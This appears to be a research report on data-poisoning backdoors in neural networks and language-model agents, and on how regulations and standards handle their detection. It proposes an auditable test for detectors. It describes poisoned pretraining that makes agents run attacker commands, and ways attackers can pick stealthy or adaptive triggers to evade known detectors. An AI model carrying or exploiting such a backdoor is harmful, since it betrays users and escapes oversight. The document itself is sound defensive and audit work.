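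Souly and colleagues left open whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that some do. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens and then trained them on clean data to act as agents that run computer commands. The backdoor made an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every triggered prompt and counted the attack as successful on that prompt if the agent ran the command at least once.

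When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the attack on the largest model, which had four billion parameters, succeeded on 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was a kind of text that can occur naturally, and on 10.5% if it was a rare string. When only 0.0005% was poisoned, or 2,500 documents, the attack with the rare string succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, compared with zero when the trigger was absent. The result at 0.0005% comes from a single training run. The corpus was always the same size, so the effect of the number of poisoned documents cannot be separated from that of their share. But a 1.4% chance of running an attacker's program is a serious risk for an agent that many people use.

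Published tests of detectors use much higher poisoning rates than these. Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry only on fine-tuning data, and the lowest rate they tested was 1%, more than 6,000 times the rate for Souly and colleagues' largest model. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample, one GPU would take between 36 and 90 days to score the roughly 155 million documents in that model's corpus, and probably longer, since web documents are longer than factual questions.

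Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter for pretraining data would need a near-perfect detection rate. They recommend controlling where the data comes from and, because some poison may still get through, checking an agent's commands before they run.

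## What current laws and standards ask about poisoned training data

The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions data poisoning, but the relevant articles do not yet apply as of December 2026. Some technical standards and official guidance documents call for developers to search for poisoned samples, while others call only for records of where the data came from or limits on who can change it.

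### Two articles of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets detailed design rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in employment, education or migration. Article 15(5), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires technical solutions for these systems' cybersecurity to include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that manipulate the training data. It names no detection method and sets no detection rate. The European Commission's explanatory page, *Article 15*, adds only that the solutions should suit the system's risks and context.

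Article 10 of the EU AI Act deals with data governance. Its text before the Act's 2026 amendment, set out in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), covers the origin of the data, labelling, cleaning, gaps and bias. The article requires providers, meaning the companies that put a system on the market under their own name, to take measures to detect certain biases, but it does not mention poisoning.

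Datasets must also be "to the best extent possible, free of errors". A stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign is an error, so this rule arguably covers dirty-label poison. But 250 wrong labels among 50,000 images are an error rate of only 0.5%, which a provider might well defend as the best possible. Clean-label poison is harder to count as an error, because its labels are correct.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as those covered by EU safety law. According to Danish Standards' *Digital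 Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly meant to let companies see the necessary standards before the rules apply.

### A draft standard with a clause on detection

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing those standards together. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The draft standard on cybersecurity is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026).

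The draft's structure closely follows Article 15(5). Separate subclauses cover preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning, and later ones cover "poisoning resistance testing", acceptance criteria and documentation. Its stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution achieves its goal.

Standards bodies sell the full draft, and the free preview ends in the definitions, so it does not show whether the acceptance criteria include a minimum detection rate or a list of attacks. The page numbers suggest that the draft covers poisoning only briefly. The subclause on detecting poisoned data fits on one page, and the one on poisoning resistance testing shares a page with three other headings.

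The contents list also includes "attacker knowledge assumptions", which would matter greatly for adaptive attacks, but places them under adversarial testing. In the draft's terminology, adversarial testing concerns deceptive inputs to a trained model. A provider might therefore have to consider how much an attacker knows when testing the finished model, but not when testing the search for poisoned data.

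The definition of "detect" covers detection based on monitoring, the system's behaviour, characteristics of the data or deviations from expected operation, whether during training, deployment or operation. Under this definition alone, a provider could claim to detect poisoning without scanning the training set, though the operative clause may be stricter. Monitoring the finished system would be a poor substitute for scanning, because a backdoored model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

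The draft's introduction also allows alternative measures where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies them in the technical documentation. This flexibility is useful because some detectors fail on certain networks or need trusted samples that a provider doesn't have. It also means an assessor may have to judge a provider's argument for not using a detector.

DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition of the draft, was open for public comment until 15 July 2026. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives a publication date of 12 January 2027, and the EU has not yet cited the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary shortcut. National members vote and comment on a draft at the enquiry stage, and if the outcome is positive, the draft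 can skip the final vote and the committee addresses the comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, an objection to its detection clause would not change the first edition.

### Data-quality standards and poison that looks correct

A second European draft, prEN 18284, covers the quality and governance of datasets. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, the German project page, lists representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness among the characteristics to be measured. A dataset with clean-label poison can score well on all four. A real speed-limit sign with a sticker on it is relevant and correctly labelled, and a few hundred such images hardly change how representative or complete a large dataset is.

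The June 2025 working draft of the dataset standard, prEN 18284, had one heading for poisoned data and another for poisoned annotations, and both referred the reader to the cybersecurity standard. A provider who follows only the dataset standard may therefore find no test for poison in it. In August 2026, DIN, the German standards body, still listed prEN 18284 as a project without a published draft. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal, lists a standard on quality management for the AI Act, EN 18286, as published in 2026 and the one on risk management as still in development.

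The international ISO/IEC 5259 series, from 2024, also covers data quality for machine learning. ISO sells these documents, so the following relies on their public summaries:

- CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-1* (2024) gives an overview and examples.
- CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2024) specifies a model of data quality, ways to measure it and guidance on reporting the results.
- CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024) sets requirements for managing data quality but does not define "a detailed process, methods or metrics".
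- CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024) describes a process that includes labelling training data.

None of the summaries mentions poisoning. The four European entries are drafts that would adopt the international texts, and they entered the enquiry stage in November 2024. An assessor would expect quality measurements and evidence of a managed process. These could reveal careless labelling but would not show whether anyone had searched for a backdoor.

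### The methods in Spain's guide

Spain's AI supervisory agency has published more specific advice on meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, based on a pilot programme with companies (AESIA, 2025). The agency wrote the non-binding guide to help providers until the European standards are ready. It names several techniques for finding poisoned data, but none of the detectors designed to find backdoors in a network's representations.

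| Technique | How it works | Weakness against backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score | Flags values many standard deviations from a variable's mean | Each pixel of a sticker can have an ordinary value |
| Local Outlier Factor | Flags points in sparser surroundings than their neighbours | Poisoned samples can form a dense group of their own |
| Isolation Forest | Flags points that a few random splits separate from the rest | Poisoned samples may not be unusual on any measured variable |
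| STRIP | Disturbs the data in a controlled way and compares the results | The trigger may stop working when disturbed |
| RONI | Rejects data that make the model less accurate | A backdoor can leave ordinary accuracy unchanged |

RONI ("reject on negative impact") is the least suited to backdoors. It can catch data that damage a model's general performance, which is the aim of some other poisoning attacks. But the backdoors that Tran and colleagues planted in CIFAR-10 did no such damage, so RONI would have given a provider no reason to reject the poisoned images.

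The first three methods also depend on the input the provider chooses, which AESIA does not specify. On raw pixels, they would probably fail for the same reason that spectral signatures do.

AESIA's guide also advises providers to check that a variable follows a bell curve before using Z-scores, and to investigate outliers before deleting them, because rare values can be valid. It recommends recording the statistical distribution of the training data and checking regularly that it remains stable. These checks can reveal large changes made after the first record, but not poison that was already in the data.

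One of the guide's invented examples is a system that recognises employees from biometric data and records their attendance. A malicious user could alter the labels so that the system associates the user's own data with a colleague. The provider responds by using STRIP during training and protecting the system against changed labels. The example includes no detection rate, false-positive rate or test with planted poison.

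The guide's list of documents shows roughly what an assessor would see. The provider records its cybersecurity plan, the people and assets involved, the weaknesses that could allow poisoning, the control applied to each weakness, and the parameters used to measure and monitor security. The user manual also lists the weaknesses in the training data and their controls. A provider could fill in such a list by writing "Isolation Forest" next to "poisoned samples in the training set". The assessor would then know which method the provider used, but would need more information to judge whether it could have worked.

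### Records of origin in the ETSI standard

ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, has a finished standard that applies more widely. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) covers AI systems in general, including generative AI, but not systems that academics build only for research. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and announced it the following month (ETSI, 2026). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. Companies can follow it voluntarily, whether or not the AI Act classes their system as high-risk.

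The standard distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). It requires developers to analyse threats to their systems and recommends that this analysis include data poisoning. It also requires them to apply "checks and sanitisation" to the data they can access, and to repeat this when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. It defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating data to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content. Developers therefore have to look for poison, but the standard does not specify a method or how thorough the search must be.

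For public training data, the standard relies on records instead. It notes that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", so they must document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how they use it. The records should include at least the source, such as a web page's address, and the date and time of collection.

These records would help with the expired-domain attack described earlier. If researchers report that someone bought a domain in March and replaced its pictures, a developer can look up which images were downloaded from that domain after the purchase. This works even for poison that no detector can separate from clean data, but only after someone has discovered the attack. By then, the model may have been in use for years.

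ETSI also requires an audit trail for datasets and a way to track versions. An assessor could check these against the developer's files, which is easier than judging a detector's results. The standard recommends that operators analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour, including behaviour caused by poisoning, and that developers use independent security testers.

A separate ETSI guide from May 2025 gives examples of how to meet each provision in the standard's earlier version. For sanitisation, a company training a fraud detector should remove incorrect or malicious entries. A company training a large language model should scan its text for bias, offensive language and duplicates. These checks would probably miss most of the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, where the signs of poison were a trigger phrase and gibberish.

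The guide does not cover how to verify conformity with the provisions. ETSI planned a separate specification for this, TS 104 216. Wired-Gov reported that it was still in development in January 2026. Without it, two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a duplicate filter counts as sanitisation against poisoning.

### Cars and American guidance

A classifier that reads road signs for a car falls largely outside the AI Act's timetable. Cars have their own EU approval rules, and the Commission only has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing certain new rules for them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is more specific to car makers. It covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including errors and inadequate outputs that could make a vehicle behave dangerously.

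ISO also sells this document. Its public summary does not mention poisoning and names no detector or threshold. The summary focuses on faults and shortcomings in the AI itself, whereas a backdoor results from a deliberate attack. An assessor would look for evidence that the AI is safe enough for its role in the vehicle, but a sign classifier could pass extensive road tests and still have a backdoor.

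The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and possible defences. Its 2025 edition, AI 100-2, describes backdoor poisoning and detectors that look for outliers in a network's representations, including activation clustering. Unlike most of the other documents, it also discusses the limits of these methods. According to the taxonomy, data sanitisation works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the training data and less well against stealthy attacks, which agrees with the results for Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch.

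The taxonomy is a voluntary reference. It sets no detection rate or poison rate, and companies do not have to produce evidence to comply with it. An assessor could still use it to question a provider who reports good results only for heavily poisoned data.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on AI data security in May 2025. It treats maliciously modified data as one of three main risks, along with weaknesses in the data supply chain and changes in the data over time. Most of its advice concerns provenance, access control and integrity. It recommends that developers track the origin of their data, encrypt it, restrict access to it and use cryptographic hashes and digital signatures to reveal unauthorised changes.

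A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. An assessor can recompute the hash to confirm that a dataset has not changed since the developer recorded the code. But if the dataset was already poisoned when the developer received it, the hash will still match.

The agencies also recommend anomaly detection before training to find and remove suspicious data points. Their guidance does not set a threshold or specify which attacks a detector should catch. Like the NIST taxonomy, it is not binding.

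### Who chooses the detector, and how

The documents differ most in whether they call for a search and in what evidence a developer would have to show.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Search for poison | Method or threshold | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | In force, applies from December 2027 at the earliest | Required where appropriate | None | Description of security measures |
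| AI Act, Article 10 | Same | Not mentioned | None | Records of origin, labelling and cleaning |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | Has a subclause on detection | Acceptance criteria not public | Records of measures and tests |
| prEN 18284 | In development | Refers to the cybersecurity standard | Data-quality metrics | Dataset quality results |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Published | Not in the public summaries | None for poison | Quality reports and process records |
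| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | Not in the public summary | None in the summary | Safety evidence for the vehicle's AI |
| AESIA's guide | Non-binding | Recommended | Several methods, no detection rate | List of weaknesses and controls |
| ETSI's standard | Adopted, voluntary | Checks and sanitisation required | None | Audit trail and source records |
| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary reference | Described as a defence | Several methods, no threshold | None required |
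| CISA and partners | Non-binding guidance | Recommended | Anomaly detection, no threshold | Source records, hashes and signatures |

With the possible exception of prEN 18282, these documents let the developer choose the detector. Suppose a training set contains the Adap-Patch poison that Qi and colleagues planted in CIFAR-10. One developer runs activation clustering, which caught none of the poison in Qi and colleagues' first study, and truthfully records that it flagged nothing. Another runs confusion training, which caught 96.0% in their later study. Both developers have used a published detection method and could describe it as a check under the ETSI standard.

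Every flag takes time to investigate, and an unexplained one may raise awkward questions. A developer can avoid this by choosing a less sensitive threshold or a detector that rarely flags anything. Under the AI Act, most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own conformity, so a system might go on sale without any outsider questioning that choice. A market surveillance authority could later argue that the detection measure was not appropriate, but it would have no agreed detection rate to cite unless the final version of prEN 18282 sets a clear minimum.

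A testable requirement would have to specify the attacks as well as the detection rate. Otherwise, a developer could accurately report SPECTRE's strong results against ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 and leave out its failures against adaptive ones, because none of the published provisions would clearly require the developer to report both.

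## A detector test written as an auditable data requirement

An instruction to "run a backdoor detector" lets the developer make nearly every decision that affects the result. Naming the detector helps only a little. For activation clustering, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation lists two rules for deciding which cluster is poisoned, and BackdoorBench's *defense.ac* lists four. If two developers applied different rules to the same network and data, one could accurately report thousands of flags and the other none.

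An auditor can check a requirement that fixes such choices in advance. The developer must also show that those choices work on poisoned data that someone else planted.

### A sample requirement

For a road-sign classifier with 50,000 training images, such a requirement might read:

1. Data: The developer records a cryptographic hash of the training images and labels, and the source and collection date of every image. Any change to the data requires a new test.
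2. Detector: The developer submits the detector's code, software versions, network, training settings, layer and threshold rule. None of these may change once the test begins.
3. Trusted sample: The developer states how many trusted images the detector uses, where they came from and who checked them. They may not share a source with the training data.
4. Original data: The developer runs the detector on the training set with five random seeds chosen by the auditor, and reports all five results.
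5. Planted poison: The auditor plants poisoned samples in copies of the training set. The attacks are a pasted patch, a blended picture, clean labels, a source-specific trigger, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, each at 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% of the whole set. Each combination of attack and rate gets 20 copies, each with a new trigger, target class and random seed. If an attack works less than half the time without a detector, the auditor drops it at that rate and reports this.
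6. Pass mark: The developer submits the flags before learning which samples the auditor planted. The detector catches a copy if, after removal and retraining, the attack succeeds on at most 5% of triggered inputs. It may miss one copy in 20 for each combination.
7. Flagged samples: Two people inspect the samples flagged in the original data, or a random 500 if there are more. They record a decision and a reason for each, and the developer keeps everything removed.
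8. Records: The developer keeps the data, code, settings, scores, flags and decisions, including those from failed runs, for as long as the model is in use.

### What each clause prevents

Without the hash, a developer could test an older or cleaner version of the data. The hash does not show that the released model was trained on the same files, so the auditor would also need the training logs or a rerun of the training.

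Software versions matter because benchmark results are consistent only within a given version, as Nicolae and colleagues tell users of their toolbox. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* specifies the exact version of the code behind its results. That code replaces the standard routine for computing singular vectors, which ran out of memory on the test machine.

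A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. In these experiments, activation clustering raised false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 with only two of the five seeds. If that proportion is typical, a developer who wants an empty list and may pick the seed has an 84% chance of getting one within two tries.

The choice of layer can matter just as much. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) examines adapters, small sets of weights that developers add to an existing language model. An adapter's position in the model had a larger effect on how well backdoored adapters stood out than moderate changes in adapter size did. That detector inspects weights rather than training data, but SPECTRE also seemed to fail on some class pairs because of the layer.

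A threshold can stop working when the training settings change. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* set its threshold at the highest score of any clean model in a reference group. Two other clean models, trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, scored 5% and 6% above the threshold, producing false alarms. The original false-positive rate had been measured only on models with the same training settings.

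The trusted sample needs a documented origin because an attacker may have tampered with it too. *CLIBE* (2024) cites earlier work in which poisoning 1% of a supposedly clean dataset cut one model-level detector's accuracy score by almost 40%. The risk depends on the detector, since SCAn still worked with up to 17% of its trusted images contaminated.

The test must cover several poison rates because a detector that works at one rate may fail at another. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes a score that tends to be high for poisoned samples at low poison rates. At a 10% poison rate, every poisoned sample scored lower than every clean one.

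Spectral signatures also failed at a 10% poison rate in the CIFAR-10 experiments with activation clustering. A random poisoned image outranked a random clean one 93% of the time at a 1% poison rate, but only 55% of the time at 10%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The study doesn't explain this, but a likely reason is that poison made up half of the target class at that rate, so the class mean was equally far from the poisoned and clean groups.

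The rule on flagged samples preserves evidence of a possible attack. A developer who deletes them without inspecting them may get a clean model but will never learn whether an attack took place. Inspection has limits, because annotators miss most clean-label poison and a detector with a fixed removal quota flags samples even in clean data. Keeping the removed samples allows them to be examined again if someone later suspects an attack.

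### Planting known poison

The test with planted poison is called a seeded test, a name unrelated to random seeds. Airport security also uses seeded tests. The UK Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library* contains fictional threat images approved for the country's aviation screening equipment, which projects them into X-ray pictures of real bags. According to the recitals of an EU regulation reproduced by Lexploria, the equipment should also show screeners whether they responded correctly. Agence Europe reported that the regulation, which took effect in February 2008, called for a minimum and maximum share of planted images, regular updates to the library and a review at least every two years.

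To test a detector on a dataset, the auditor copies the dataset, adds triggers to some samples, changes labels where the attack requires it, and keeps a list of the altered samples. The developer runs the detector on the copy without seeing the list. Comparing the flagged samples with the list gives the detection rate and the false-positive rate, and the toolbox has a function for this. The auditor also needs to check that the attack works, because if the model never learns the backdoor, its absence is not evidence that the detector stopped it.

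*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* reports a test much like this, although one person both poisoned the data and ran the detectors. The software withholds the list of poisoned samples from the detectors and then generates an assurance report.

For the chest X-ray run in which activation clustering made no errors, the report's headline is instead that a combined score found all the poisoned images when it flagged exactly as many images as were poisoned. A real defender would not know that number. Under the same rule, spectral signatures found only 31.1% of the poisoned images. The software is designed to put the strongest evidence in the headline, so an auditor should decide beforehand which figure counts.

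A seeded test measures only the detector, so the developer still has to search the original dataset, and should do so separately. SPECTRE, for example, removes samples from only one class, so it could remove planted poison and miss a real attack in another class. The developer must also keep the planted copies out of any released model's training data.

### Three hundred samples or twenty plantings

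Suppose a detector finds all n planted samples. If its true miss rate is p and the samples are independent trials, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For larger n, this is close to 3/n.

| Independent trials without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
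| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

But 300 samples planted in one copy are closer to one trial than to 300 independent trials, because they share a trigger, a target class and a trained network. A detector that picks the wrong class misses all of them. Activation clustering's all-or-nothing results in the tests by Qi and colleagues fit this pattern.

If a detector stops all 20 separate plantings, each with its own trigger and training run, the bound on the share of plantings it fails to stop is about 14%. The 1% bound is for the share of individual samples missed.

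Spreading the 300 samples over 20 copies, 15 in each, would help only if samples in the same copy were not strongly correlated. If their correlation is ρ, the effective number of trials is roughly 300/(1 + 14ρ), which is 300 at ρ = 0, about 38 at ρ = 0.5 and 20 at ρ = 1. An auditor who has seen no misses cannot estimate ρ, so the safe choice is to count each copy as one trial.

Privacy auditors face a similar problem when they insert marked examples, called canaries, into training data and test whether the finished model reveals which ones it was trained on. Inserting many canaries at once lets the auditor train only one model (*Let's Ask Gauss*, 2026). But *UniAud* (2025) points out that canaries in the same run influence one another, so their results are not independent in the way that results from separate runs are. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) concludes that a single run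 is enough only if the algorithm under audit has at least as many independent sources of random noise as there are canaries. A backdoor test is further from meeting that condition, because its planted samples share a trigger by design.

The pass mark has to allow for chance misses. Six attacks at three rates make 18 combinations, or 360 copies at 20 per combination. A good detector that misses one copy in 100 has an 82% chance of catching all 20 copies in a given set, but a 3% chance of catching all 360. If it may miss one copy per set, its chance of passing the whole test rises to 74%. Under the same rule, a poor detector that misses one copy in five has only a 7% chance of passing a given set. Allowing a miss weakens the guarantee, because one miss in 20 raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 14% to 22%.

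Computing time also limits the number of copies. Confusion training would need 2.5 GPU-hours per run on a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, or 900 GPU-hours for 360 copies, not counting any retraining. The feature-strength method would need about 380 GPU-hours per run, or about 137,000 for the same number of copies.

Neither the 1% nor the 14% bound covers attacks outside the tested set, and a small change can take an attack outside it. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used planted poison to configure a detector for language models that act as classifiers. They made ten clean and ten backdoored copies of the model under test, using a trigger they knew, and chose the layer and one other setting that worked best on those copies. One version of the detector then caught all ten models whose trigger was "magnificent", a word that its design should make hard to detect, but none of the ten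 whose trigger was "fabulous magnificent". The longer trigger had a drawback for the attacker, because other words of praise also set off the backdoor fairly often.

### Mithridates and the resistance of a training pipeline

A detector doesn't have to find every poisoned sample if the few it misses cannot plant a backdoor. How many it can afford to miss depends on the training pipeline, meaning the network, the data and the training settings. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, proposed a way to measure this without knowing the attack:

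1. Create a random pattern that covers 5% of each input, and choose a label for it.
2. Check that a model trained without the pattern does not already respond to it.
3. Train 27 models, adding the pattern and label to between 0.001% and 1% of the training set.
4. Find the poison rate at which the backdoor reaches about half its maximum success rate. This is the pipeline's resistance point.

The pattern is deliberately easier to learn than a realistic trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that attackers have no reason to use a larger trigger, because patches that cover 2% to 10% of an image can already fool unpoisoned models. The result should therefore be a lower limit on how much poisoned data a realistic attack needs. It was 0.006% of the training set (three images) on CIFAR-10 and 0.004% (about 51 of 1.3 million images) on ImageNet.

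They then trained 360 models to search for settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of random label noise, that make backdoors harder to learn without reducing accuracy much. The table converts their CIFAR-10 resistance points into numbers of images.

| Backdoor | Original settings | More resistant settings |
|---|---|---|
| Test pattern covering 5% of the image | 3 | 16 |
| Clean labels, faint optimised pattern | 9 | 33 |
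| One trigger, two target labels | about 27 | about 72 |
| Single pixel | 97 | 294 |
| Pattern that moves and changes size | 128 | 388 |

The single-pixel figure fits the results of Hayase and colleagues, whose one-pixel attack passed a 50% success rate between 62 and 125 images.

In the test-pattern experiment, the new settings lowered ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 86.5%. Raising the resistance point about ninefold reduced accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and raising it about a hundredfold reduced accuracy by 42.4 points. The resistant settings can also reduce accuracy on rare classes, as they did for cats when the researchers removed 90% of the cat images.

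An auditor could repeat the measurement in about four GPU-hours, training 27 models at eight to ten minutes each. The results also show that a detection rate is a poor pass mark. A detector that catches 98% of 500 poisoned images misses ten. Those ten are enough for the clean-label attack to reach its resistance point under the original settings, but not under the more resistant ones. The sample requirement therefore uses the attack success rate after retraining.

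*Mithridates* does not show whether a dataset is already poisoned. Its lower limit is an empirical result, checked against four realistic attacks on CIFAR-10, and does not cover attackers who use knowledge of the model to design triggers. The resistance point is where an attack reaches half its maximum success rate, so smaller amounts of poison may still work some of the time.

Later audit research has mostly examined finished models. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) considers an auditor who must work out which of a language model's tasks someone has poisoned, without having the poisoned examples or an input known to activate the attack. Hughes and colleagues released all their backdoored models, so other researchers can compare trigger-recovery methods on the same set. Tests of finished models could supplement a check of the training data, but they don't show whether a developer searched that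 data competently.

### A published test and an informed attacker

With a fixed, public test, anyone can repeat the check, developers know what they have to achieve, and auditors can compare results across companies. The test would catch attackers who copy a standard attack without considering the detector. Because the data is preserved, if someone discovers a new kind of attack two years later, an investigator can run a better detector on it and trace any poisoned samples to their source.

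But attackers also learn from publication what to evade. If the rules name SPECTRE, an attacker can prepare Adap-Patch. Standard tests also leave out some of the choices attackers have. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) points out that researchers usually build backdoored test models with default training settings, which make the backdoor effective and the training efficient. An attacker who controls training might accept a weaker backdoor that is harder to detect. An attacker who supplies only data can make a similar trade-off, as in Adap-Blend.

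A public test can also encourage compliance without protection. A developer could adjust the threshold until the detector passes on the listed attacks, file the certificate and stop looking for backdoors. The auditor could make this harder by publishing the types of attack but drawing the triggers at random only after the developer has submitted the detector. It could also update the list regularly, as airport authorities do with their threat images. To prove that the draw was fair, the auditor could publish a hash of its random seed beforehand and reveal the seed afterwards. If the law prescribes a particular detector, these measures would not conceal it.

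A regulator could require a particular method, set a performance target, or rely mainly on controls over where data come from.

| Approach | What the auditor checks | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandated detector | Whether a rerun gives the same flags | Simple and repeatable | Attackers know which detector to evade |
| Performance target | Whether the developer's detector passes a seeded test | Developers can adopt better detectors | Covers only the tested attacks |
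| Provenance controls, with detection as a supplement | Sources, access rights and hashes, then the detector's results | Limits and traces even poison that no detector finds | A trusted source may itself supply poison |

A performance target is better than a mandated detector, because the ranking of detectors changes with the network, the dataset and the attack. A mandated detector would be easier to enforce but might not suit the data being tested.

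Provenance controls instead limit how much any one attacker can contribute. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest quotas for contributors, and their resistance points indicate how strict these would have to be. Under the original CIFAR-10 settings, a quota below the lowest resistance point would allow two images per person and require at least 25,000 contributors. Under the more resistant settings, it could allow 15 images and require about 3,300 contributors. An attacker with several accounts could still exceed the quota, so the developer would have to verify contributors' identities.

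Records of origin can also help with detection, depending on how they are used. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes a defence that groups training samples by source and looks for sources that change the model's performance, measured by default as accuracy. Like RONI, it would probably miss most backdoors. Source records are more useful for deciding which samples to inspect first, and for removing everything a contributor supplied once one of their samples proves to be poisoned.

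For a road-sign dataset from known photographers, a developer could combine such controls with a seeded test at reasonable cost. For text collected from millions of websites, the developer cannot verify every contributor. If the detector also needs a model trained on the data, testing it on 20 poisoned copies would mean training 20 large models. GradSentry would avoid that training, but its published tests cover only fine-tuning data.
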